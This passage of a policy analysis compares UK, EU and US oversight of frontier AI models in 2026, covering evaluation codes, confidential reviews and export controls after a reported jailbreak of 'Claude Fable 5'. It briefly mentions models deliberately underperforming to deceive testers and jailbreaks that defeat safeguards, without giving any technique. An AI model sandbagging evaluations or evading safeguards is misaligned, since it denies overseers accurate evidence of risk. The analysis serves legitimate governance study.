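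The code's chapter on safety and security sets out a process much like the six steps described earlier. A developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. For each risk, it develops scenarios, models how they could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm.

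The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". This flexibility helps when data are scarce, but a developer could formally meet the requirement with one word and state none of the assumptions behind it. To compare two developers' "moderate" risks, officials would have to ask for the reasoning behind each.

The code requires testers to elicit a model's capabilities in ways that reduce the chance of missing one or of being deceived by a model that deliberately underperforms. They must also at least match the effort that realistic attackers could make, which settles part of the dispute over whose effort to match. The code also asks for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, which few checklists of dangerous capabilities would reveal.

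Under the code, developers set their own risk limits. They define levels of risk in measurable terms, justify which levels are acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. They may go ahead only if the risk meets their criteria for acceptability. Two developers could therefore make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both follow the code, if the Commission accepted their reasons.

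Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exception could weaken the check where it is most useful, because the developer may have to rely on its own tests to show that the new model is similar enough.

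The developer sends its reasoning and results to the Commission's AI Office in a model report. For its most capable models, it updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

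A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million. If it put the chance of that fine at 10%, the expected cost would be €60 million, which might be less than the cost of delaying a major product. The possibility of losing the EU market may therefore deter it more than the fine.

The code's requirements are closer to the adequacy checklist than anything in British or American law is. But the AI Office still has to judge work for which there is no settled standard, because researchers don't agree on what "state of the art" risk modelling is. Until they do, a developer can defend many different methods, and an official may find it hard to show that any of them is inadequate.

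### Confidential reviews in the US

US developers also do most of their own testing, and CAISI evaluates some of their models under agreements with them. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to a Turkish news report, Cumhuriyet's *Başlıca şirketler ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak*.

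CAISI does this with about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants CAISI to get at least $84 million, which would roughly match AISI's budget.

An executive order in June asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That is long enough to run existing tests but probably not to design new ones for an unexpected capability. AISI, for example, spent five months building its Zero Energy network.

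The White House said on 3 August that it had finished a framework for these reviews, but it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still confidential in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part.

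The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records about the secret US framework for evaluating AI, and the government sent it 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed very little. Outsiders therefore can't tell what standard a model has to meet or what happens if it fails. NIST has published voluntary draft guidance on benchmarks, but nothing public shows whether the confidential reviews follow it.

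There are reasonable arguments for some secrecy. It keeps test questions out of training data, and published results on hacking could help attackers. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the reviews may be most useful for giving the government an early look at new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private. But the column also points out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

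Under either argument, the government could still publish the purpose of each test, the number of runs and the threshold without revealing any questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting results on "institutional faith" and proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluation standards. Their staff could examine classified tests, which would allow some independent challenge without publishing anything dangerous.

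#### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model that Anthropic released publicly. Its safeguards pass high-risk requests to a weaker model. In June 2026 the US government claimed that a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats safeguards, threatened these safeguards. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that in effect banned foreign users. ITPro reported that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone but described the problem as only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

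The Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, according to NDTV's *US In Talks With AI Companies For Voluntary Model Standards*. By then Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government broader early access to its models.

A jailbreak is evidence about one part of a risk model. To estimate the added harm, an official would also need to know which dangerous requests it worked on, how useful the answers were, how many people could find it, and what they could already get from other models. Anthropic's description and the government's concern could both have been right. A jailbreak that works on only 2 of 100 kinds of dangerous request is narrow, but it could still be serious if one of them is help with attacking a power station.

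The restriction could have been reasonable even if the evidence was weak, because it was easy to reverse and a small chance of severe harm can justify a short delay. But officials who act on weak evidence should say in advance what would end the restriction. Better safeguards could close a jailbreak. Broader government access might help officials find the next one sooner, but it could not close a jailbreak that had already been found.

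The episode also makes it harder to call US oversight voluntary, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its foreign customers may not feel free to refuse a government request. About a week before the Commerce Department lifted the controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the new framework was "truly voluntary after all" as one of the open questions.

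#### The September accord and state laws

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own controls, but without a standard for those controls, a company could pass the audit with poor ones.

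The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that impose some legal duties on AI developers. It also notes a proposal by OpenAI to write these duties into federal law and then override the state laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about critical incidents, normally within 15 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

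California requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. Because developers publish their frameworks, researchers can still compare a framework with the developer's later conduct. Stelling and colleagues could not do this when they scored written commitments alone. The maximum fine of $1 million is small compared with the £10 million delay in the earlier example, so the law probably depends more on embarrassment and other legal consequences than on the fine.

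### How the arrangements compare

The table applies the seven tests of adequacy to what each government has made public. It covers the rules and arrangements, not how well people carry them out.

| Test | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | To inform ministers and developers; no decision has to follow | To decide whether a developer may go ahead and whether the Commission should intervene | To improve security before release; the link to a decision is not public |
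| Coverage of pathways | AISI chooses, and tests both misuse and loss of control | Four compulsory risks and a search for others | Federal reviews stress cyber and national security; California covers catastrophic risks |
| Traceable assumptions | AISI publishes some methods; much data from developers is unverified | The AI Office receives the reasoning; outsiders see less | Federal metrics are confidential; some developers' frameworks are public |
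| Honest uncertainty | AISI's letter expresses strong doubt but gives no range | Developers have to allow for errors in a safety margin | No public federal requirement |
| Independent challenge | AISI, when a developer agrees | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the Commission | CAISI, when a developer agrees |
| Usefulness to the decision | No public thresholds | Developers set their own thresholds | No public federal thresholds |
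| Revision | AISI tests new models when it has access | Regular updates, and sooner if important facts change | No public federal schedule |

The EU has the most complete written requirements, while the US has shown that it can cut off foreign users' access to a leading model within weeks. AISI has probably published more about its own methods and mistakes than either the EU or the US, but it has the least power over a developer that refuses to cooperate.

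None of the three gives developers a public limit on harm comparable to the aviation limit described earlier. Until a developer or regulator sets one, even a careful risk estimate can't show whether the risk is acceptable.

### Whether testers should also be regulators

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should become an independent technical body but not a regulator, because enforcement would threaten the trust AISI depends on. A developer may be more willing to hand over a model with its safeguards removed if the testers can't fine the developer for what they find. Testers with enforcement powers might also favour simple tests that stand up in court over exploratory ones that reveal more.

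Separating testers from regulators also protects the evidence, because a regulator that has approved a model has a reason to overlook later signs that the approval was a mistake. A separate tester has less to lose by reporting them.

But evaluation and regulation can't be entirely separate, since a regulator without its own specialists would have to act on AISI's results. Developers would know this and might become as guarded with AISI as they would be with the regulator. The Commons committee's plan could reduce the problem by giving evaluators a legal right of access, so that they no longer needed developers' goodwill. AISI would also lose some of the informal cooperation that currently helps it.

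The EU gives both roles to the Commission, which can appoint independent experts. ARI (2026), a proposal from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government set binding standards of adequacy on a fixed cycle and accredit private verifiers. In the final phase, the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk. Developers then couldn't choose a lenient one, but a single verifier's blind spot would affect every developer's assessment in that area.

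Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that regulation is still needed alongside AISI. AISI's job is to understand dangerous capabilities and advise on them, but only the developer can change a model or limit who gets it. Even if AISI explained a danger very well, ministers might have no one they could order to fix it.

### How long voluntary access can last

Because voluntary testing did not have to wait years for legislation, AISI was able to test more than 30 models by April 2026. Voluntary testing also lets developers and testers change their methods as soon as a new kind of model appears.

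Companies may cooperate less as their cooperation becomes more important. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that voluntary sharing would probably prove insufficient as openness became more expensive for companies (CNAS, 2025). When a test result delays a model worth billions rather than a minor product, the developer has a strong reason to offer less access the next time. In a letter to President Trump in May, ARI (2026) cited the arrival of Claude Mythos in arguing for structured checks before release to replace developer-led oversight.

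A British law would help with some of these problems but might not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a developer could then stay out of the British market, and might have to if the White House had told it not to share the model. The Commission could face the same problem, though the larger EU market gives it more influence.

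Internal use is even harder to check. A law that applies at release doesn't cover a model while a company spends months using it to build its successor, and AISI's directors warn that some of these models may never be released. The Commons committee wants its regulator's powers to extend to training and testing, but most of the leading laboratories are in the US, where a British regulator can't order a training run to stop. The US government could do so if Congress gave it the power. Under its current framework, it asks for access up to 30 days before release, but the company's own researchers may have been using the model long before then.
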